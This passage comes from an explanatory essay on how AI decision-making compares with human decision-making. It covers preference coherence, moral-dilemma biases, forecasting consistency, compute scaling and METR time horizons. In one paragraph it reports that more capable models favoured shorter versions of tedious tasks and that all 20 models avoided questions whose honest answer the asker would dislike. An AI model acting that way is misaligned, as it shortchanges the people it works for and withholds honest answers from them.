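Larger models behaved more like people in one respect. Their choices between money now and money later fitted "hyperbolic" discounting more closely. Under this rule, a sum that arrives n months from now is worth 1 ÷ (1 + k × n) of its face value. With k = 0.2, an agent takes $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, since $1,100 ÷ 1.2 is only $917. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, which are worth $306 and $294 today. A year later it will want to reverse that choice, so an agent's preferences can be consistent on any one day and still conflict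 over time.

These preferences may be weaker than they appear. If a model always picks the first option, averaging its answers across both orders makes it look indifferent, so the method can record a contradiction as a tie. Many of the comparisons may also be easy, and easy comparisons rarely produce loops. Andrews reports that a 2026 stress test by Ajayi and colleagues still found substantial incoherence, and considers the strength of the original finding contested.

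Another objection is that the models only stated preferences and their answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. When the tasks were answering Quora questions, more capable models again produced fewer loops (a correlation of −0.67). Leaving out six models that strongly favoured one position on the page weakened the correlation to −0.60. On professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened it to −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the full results because a model that contradicts itself is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but it means that part of the apparent growth in coherence comes from weaker models' habit of choosing by position, such as picking option A.

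The models' preferences weren't always useful. More capable models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than the shorter version of a creative one. A model that consistently prefers to sort 40 names doesn't help a person who needs 80 sorted. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like.

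### Inaction and the word "no"

Some biases are stronger in models than in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and included a second study with 490 people. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 among the models.

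In moral dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues found that models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more so than people did. This is omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias people didn't share, so reversing the question changed the models' advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that in more natural cases, both biases persisted in models, while people showed neither.

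A preference for inaction is hard to tell apart from a moral view. Someone who refuses to put down an injured deer may simply oppose killing it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, separate the two by asking about each case twice:

- A friend is waiting for your instruction. Will you have him put down the deer?
- A friend will put down the deer unless you stop him. Will you stop him?

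Someone who wants the deer put down says yes, then no. Someone who wants it left alive says no, then yes. Two noes favour inaction whatever happens to the deer, and two yeses favour action. Lee and colleagues gave 218 such pairs to eight models. The numbers in the names below are sizes in billions of parameters, and the last row is what coin tosses would produce:

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
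|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Two of the small models were less consistent than coin flips would have been. The larger model in each family did better. These rates overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers selected cases on which different moral theories disagree. On average, models answered no to both questions in 30% of the selected cases, compared with 17% of cases chosen at random from the whole collection. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias towards inaction, but sometimes partly by making them answer yes to both questions.

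All eight models are small or fairly old. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer ones on 20 dilemmas, with different amounts of reasoning and 1.35 million questions in all. One measure compares how often a model supports an action when "yes" means support and when "no" means support. A consistent model scores 0, and one that always says "no" scores −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning. Most of this came from a bias towards the word "no" itself, and the rest from a bias towards whichever answer was printed last. Reasoning moved its score 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased without reasoning, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it strongly tended to agree with the question's wording, saying it approved when asked if it approved and that it opposed when asked if it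 opposed. This bias measured 0.42 out of 1, and was still 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested. Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases at maximum reasoning, but every model had at least one detectable bias at every setting.

Much of this inconsistency comes from the answer format. When Huang let models state decisions in their own words and had other models classify them, the decisions agreed well with the models' separate ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). The biases were also largest in dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and nearly vanished where it clearly favored one option. Users will probably get more consistent advice if they ask for a full answer instead of a yes or no.

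This also casts doubt on earlier comparisons of moral judgement in models and people. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that previous findings don't hold up.

### Were the questions familiar?

A model may pass a famous test because its training data included the answer. Many textbooks present the problem about Linda the bank teller and explain the common mistake, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model would avoid the same mistake in a new situation.

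Familiarity is hard to rule out for moral dilemmas too. Huang took most of the dilemmas word for word from published studies and considers it plausible that the models had seen them in training. This matters less for comparisons between two wordings of one dilemma, since the model would have seen the story in both. Chen and colleagues used random prices, so GPT-3.5 can't have memorised the purchases. It may still have learned the experiment's usual format, which would fit its sharp decline when they changed the wording.

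New versions of old problems are more informative than the originals. A model that solves the cab problem, in which 85% of the cabs are Green, should also solve the same problem rewritten to be about faulty machine parts, with different numbers.

### Consistently wrong, and inconsistent but good

Suppose an agent compares three options two at a time and gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that its choices form a loop works out as

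chance of a loop = p × (1 − p)

The low rate of preference loops that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest models doesn't show whether those models' preferences are good. An agent that is right 99% of the time has loops in about 1% of triples of options, and so does an agent that is wrong 99% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and an agent that always acted on those values could pass every test in this section.

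Consistent models can also disagree with each other. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster found that models differ enough in their aversion to risk to choose different investments from the same options, so they can't all be right for the same saver. One model's fixed preferences can't suit every saver either, yet GPT-3.5's choices hardly changed when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child or an elderly person. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) that avoiding human biases is also not enough for good decision-making.

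A slightly inconsistent agent can still forecast very well. Suppose an event is 90% likely. A forecaster who gives the event and its opposite 50% each is perfectly consistent, and her Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster gives the event 90% and its opposite 15%. Because these add up to 105%, a bookmaker could charge him $1.05 for two tickets, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, and keep 5 cents either way. But his average Brier score is about 0.091, almost the best possible score of 0.090.

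He could still improve his score by lowering both numbers by 2.5 points, to 87.5% and 12.5%. The gain would be less than 0.001, but he would get it whether or not the event happened. Inconsistent forecasts can always be improved in this way, so an ideal forecaster has to be consistent, while a good one only has to keep the inconsistencies small.

Some behaviour that looks irrational is also useful. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) gives the example of learning programs that sometimes act at random. Similarly, someone who occasionally orders an unfamiliar dish may seem to contradict her ranking of the menu, but she may find a new favourite.

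In practice, consistency and accuracy often go together. Paleka and colleagues, cited by Andrews, found that models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate, although even models that reasoned at length often contradicted themselves. When another group trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts, the model contradicted itself less often, even though the training didn't target consistency. Consistency checks are therefore useful for questions that won't resolve for ten years, because nothing else about the forecasts can be scored yet.

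Andrews goes further and proposes penalising inconsistency during training. He stresses that this can only supplement other training signals, because a model that spent every budget on coffee would be consistent and so avoid the penalty.

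## What sets the size and timing of the gap

How far machines outperform people varies widely across the cases so far, and researchers know the best possible score in only a few of them. Where the share of the human shortfall that machines remove depends on a guess at the best possible score, the table includes that guess.

| Case and measure | People | Machine | Ceiling | Share of the shortfall removed |
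|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endings: safe moves in the hardest positions | 91.7% | 100% | 100%, known | 100% |
| Chess games: rating | 2882 | 3665 | 3700–3800, a guess | 85–96% |
| Go: rating | Under 3,900 | 5,185 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limit poker: big blinds lost per 1,000 hands to a perfect opponent | Unknown | 0.986 | 0, known | Unknown |
| Bail: missed court dates per 1,000 defendants | 112 | 84 | Unknown | 25% if the ceiling is 0, 67% if it is 70 |
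| Diagnosis on admission to hospital | 78.9% | 81.6% | Unknown | 13% if the ceiling is 100%, 24% if it is 90% |
| World events: Brier score on market questions | 0.060 | 0.055 | Unknown | 8% if the ceiling is 0, about half if it is 0.050 |
| Ventures: pairs in the right order | 67% | 79% | Unknown | 36% if the ceiling is 100%, 52% if it is 90% |
| Vending machine: money after a simulated year | No comparable result | $11,182 | About $63,000, estimated | Unknown |
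| Budget choices: consistency | 0.980 | 0.998 | 1, known | 90% |

The first row reaches 100% by definition, because the machine is the tablebase that sets the ceiling. In the four rows with two guesses, switching guesses changes the share by a factor of 1.4 to about 6, so the table is too imprecise to rank bail against medicine or forecasting. It does separate chess and the budget test, where machines have removed most of the human shortfall, from the cases where they may have removed only a little.

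### Five possible causes of a large gap

One explanation is that machines outperform people where people are limited by how much they can compute. This fits chess, Go and poker. It fits bail decisions least well, because the program's advantage over judges requires very little computing power, and a simple points-based scoring table would probably retain some of it.

Another condition is that people started far below the ceiling. Where people already score near the ceiling, a machine can gain only a few points, even if it removes most of the remaining shortfall. The budget test fits this condition worst, because the shortfall GPT-3.5 reduced by 90% was so small that few shoppers would notice it.

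Machines might also do well where they have access to the relevant facts. Heart testing doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because the program identified high-risk patients whom doctors had missed, even though it lacked some of the doctors' information.

Fast, accurate feedback explains much of the gap in games, where a program can learn the result of its choices millions of times. This explanation fits ventures worst, because a crowdfunding campaign takes weeks and nobody gave the models practice at ranking campaigns, though they may have read about how thousands of earlier ones turned out. Even plentiful feedback isn't always enough, as KataGo's blind spot shows.

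The last possible cause is whether someone can write down the goal. "Make a profit" is about as clear as a goal can be, yet the best vending-machine agent earned 18% of what its designers think good play would earn. The table is a poor test of this cause, though, because it leaves out decisions without an agreed goal, which can't be scored.

Chess, Go and poker have nearly all of these features, and ten rows are too few to show which one matters most. I suspect that being able to practise many times matters more than having a clear goal. Someone could test this by letting a model practise running a simulated shop thousands of times and then giving it a shop with different products and suppliers.

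### What ten times the computing power buys

Where computation is the main limit, progress has been steady but increasingly expensive. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from five fields and compared performance with the computing power behind it:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance it accounts for | Data points |
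|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error in temperature | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 for matching the real shape | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In each field they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computing power. For weather it is

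average error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power)

Removing one degree of error from a temperature forecast takes about 1,000 times as much computing power, and removing two degrees takes about a million times as much. Computing power at NOAA, the American weather agency, grew by about 48% a year, or roughly a thousandfold every 18 years. The error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

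Weather models need much more computation as they become more detailed. They divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions produces eight times as many. Between 1979 and 2016, the European weather centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres to 9, which by the same rule takes about 12,700 times as much computation. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100.

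In chess and Go, the pattern depends partly on the choice of units. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by about four. "Ten times the computing power for four times the odds" sounds better than "exponential computing power for linear gains", but both describe the same result.

A correlation of this kind can't show that computing power caused the improvement, because software got better over the same years. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers test the effect directly, for example by letting a one-hour forecast run for two hours. The chess figure works out at 73 points per doubling, the same as Stockfish gained in a direct test of this kind with slower games.

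I would put less weight on the last two rows. The protein result has only five data points, and the oil result comes from one company, after the researchers dropped three others for sparse or suspicious data. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which the researchers estimate raised its success rate at finding oil by 11 percentage points a year. But the success rate for a given amount of computing fell by 14 points a year, as companies used up the easier sites. Neither figure can hold for two decades, since a success rate can't move by more than 100 points, but they do show how a machine can improve without getting better results.

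Exponential growth in computing was affordable because its price kept falling. If the price stopped falling, each further improvement of the same size would cost ten times as much as the one before. Better software is the other way to improve performance. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with a supercomputer.

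### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

More computing power helps only up to a limit, and estimates of that limit can change. Meteorologists have believed for about sixty years that nobody can usefully forecast a particular day's weather more than two weeks ahead.

The estimate goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in today's measurements is a seventh of the error that makes a forecast useless. Then

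limit = 5 days × log₂ 7 ≈ 14 days

On this reasoning, halving the starting error would always add another five days. Under Edward Lorenz's "butterfly effect", each halving adds less time than the one before, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. If the first halving adds four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain never exceeds eight days. A 2019 study found that even a tenfold reduction in today's starting errors would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes only to about 15 days.

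Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for better starting conditions using GraphCast, a forecasting model that learned from past weather instead of solving physical equations:

1. Take the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, and run a two-day forecast from it.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that followed.
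3. Calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and adjust all of them to reduce it.
4. Repeat up to 100 times, then make the forecast three days longer and continue.

The study made adjusted forecasts from 732 starting times. Ten days ahead, they had 86% less squared error on average than the unadjusted ones, and the smallest reduction was 77%. In 61 cases, the study continued the process up to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33.

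Nobody can yet use this to forecast next month's weather, because step 2 requires already knowing what that weather will be. Vonich and Hakim also tested a version that a forecaster could use today, applying the average of all their corrections to the ordinary starting conditions. This reduced the error by only 1–2%, because most of each correction was specific to its day.

Some of the correction also made up for GraphCast's own faults. In Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, the same adjusted starting conditions cut the four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two adjusted snapshots of the atmosphere.

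GraphCast may be a poor test of the butterfly argument, which depends on tiny errors growing rapidly. The version Vonich and Hakim used divides the world into squares of one degree, about 111 kilometres at the equator, and does not reproduce that rapid growth. They reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, where tiny errors do grow rapidly. That is a reasonable point, but they had also adjusted the starting conditions to match that same weather. Their result weakens the case for a firm two-week limit but does not establish a new limit.

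The ceiling as defined here depends on the information available, so it hasn't moved for today's forecasters. But the estimate of what forecasters could achieve with better measurements may have changed. There is no comparable physical theory for the limit on forecasting elections, which some researchers think people have nearly reached, so I would be even less confident in any estimate of that limit.

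### When rivals have machines too

The share of the shortfall removed measures how much closer one decision-maker gets to the ideal. In a competition, the reward also depends on what competitors are using.

Suppose two shops each make a profit of 10. A pricing program costs 2 and takes 5 of profit from a rival that doesn't have one. The first shop's profit is then:

| | Rival has no program | Rival has the program |
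|---|---|---|
| No program | 10 | 5 |
| Program | 13 | 8 |

Each shop does better by buying the program, whatever the other does, so both buy it and both end up with 8. They are poorer than before, even though their pricing decisions have improved. Kasparov likewise lost much of his advantage over Topalov once both had computers.

Rivals' gains from better decisions cancel out when they are dividing a fixed prize. If two hospitals both get better at diagnosis, their gains don't cancel out, because more of their patients recover. In other cases the benefit goes to someone outside the contest. As more AI systems bet on prediction markets, each finds fewer mistakes to profit from, but anyone who reads the prices gets a better forecast.

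Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 suggests that ideal decision-makers might not trade at all if they started with the same beliefs and their only reason to trade is private information. Suppose Ann offers Ben shares for $50 because of something she has learned. Ben should ask himself why she wants to sell, and the theorem implies that no price will suit them both.

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) claim to invert this theorem, with trade arising when machines have identical computing power, but they prove a narrower result. In their model, two players each commit at the start to an endless sequence of moves that repeats after a fixed number of rounds. A longer repeating pattern represents more computing power.

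Their example is Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. Suppose the first repeats heads-tails and the second repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each of the first player's moves meets each of the second's exactly once, so neither can exploit the timing of the other's moves. The first player wins half the rounds and could win at most two-thirds, by always showing tails. With longer patterns, the players can make the possible gain from switching patterns as small as they like, which amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

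If both patterns have the same length, each position in one always meets the same position in the other. A player who wins half the rounds or fewer could then switch to a pattern that wins every round, so the players never reach an equilibrium.

Li and Deng prove a general version for two players whose computing power grows without limit and stays proportionally close. Such players can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their pattern lengths always differ. When players may choose patterns shorter than their maximum, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium, because one player could always gain at least a third of a point a round by switching strategies.

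This paper shows that giving both sides more computing power needn't settle a contest between them. It uses "trade" only as a name for failing to reach an equilibrium. The model has no goods, prices or private information, and the players can't react to each other. The paper therefore doesn't show that identical machines would trade with each other, or support Li and Deng's warning that trading could stop if machines differ slightly.

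### How long machines took to pass people

AI Impacts (2020), a research group, estimated how long machines took to cross the range of human ability in several tasks:

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 50 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
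| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The shorter times are short partly because they cover less improvement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* starts from systems that were already close to experts, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) leaves out the 14 or more years computers took to reach the level of an untrained person. The list also can't include tasks on which machines have never caught up, so it probably understates the typical wait.

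The time machines take to cross the human range is roughly the width of that range divided by their speed of progress. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year. At that speed, going from 1000, a weak amateur's rating, to Carlsen's 2882 takes 1,882 ÷ 37.6 ≈ 50 years, which agrees with AI Impacts' figure.

Experts have found it hard to predict when machines will overtake people. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19 years.

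The date when machines passed people depends on the standard used. In chess, 1997 is a fair date for first parity, because Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov that year after winning a single game in 1996. Reliable superiority came later, since amateurs with ordinary computers could still improve on an engine's play in 2005, and Thompson and colleagues treat programs as superhuman from 2006. In Go, a program first beat a professional without a handicap in 2015, and by 2017 no human could compete in ordinary games, but people were still beating top programs with the ring attack years later.

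Cost, law and trust seem to affect when people adopt a system at least as much as its accuracy does. Meehl found in 1954 that formulas predicted at least as well as experts, yet seventy years later most judges with a risk score can still overrule it. In forecasting, by contrast, companies are already betting money on systems that nobody has shown to be reliably better than the best people. The Kenyan clinics also adopted their tool before any trial had shown that it made patients healthier.

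### What METR's task lengths measure

The most widely cited trend in AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the measure behind this trend. METR's researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, record which tasks an AI agent completes, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%, so it reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

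Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays a press report on METR's November update:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
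| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week |

The original paper put the doubling time at about seven months. The November figure is 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. But the recent estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% range ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since updated the measurements with much longer tasks.

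The trend suggests that agents are getting better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes, which the first vending-machine agents did badly. A week of programming involves hundreds of choices, and an agent must correct many of its own errors to complete it.

But a result that works will pass a test even if a better option existed, so a time horizon has no ceiling and doesn't measure regret. For example, an agent could complete a week-long project perfectly even though the project wasn't worth starting.

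A 50% chance of success is also far too low for many decisions. If an agent's failures came at a constant rate throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply a 99% horizon of

40 × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.58 hours, or 35 minutes

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Whether a model fails also depends partly on the particular task, not just on luck. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were which could rely on it much more than the 50% figure suggests.

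METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to fields such as self-driving, using less reliable data. It found that horizons grew similarly across fields but differed greatly in length. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or costly mistakes, all of which a shopkeeper has to deal with.

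The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real work are lower too. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

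OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Unless researchers had started giving them easier work, the length of task they could do at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. The agents seem to be getting better at difficult tasks faster than they are becoming reliable, and their reliability still varies by task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one.
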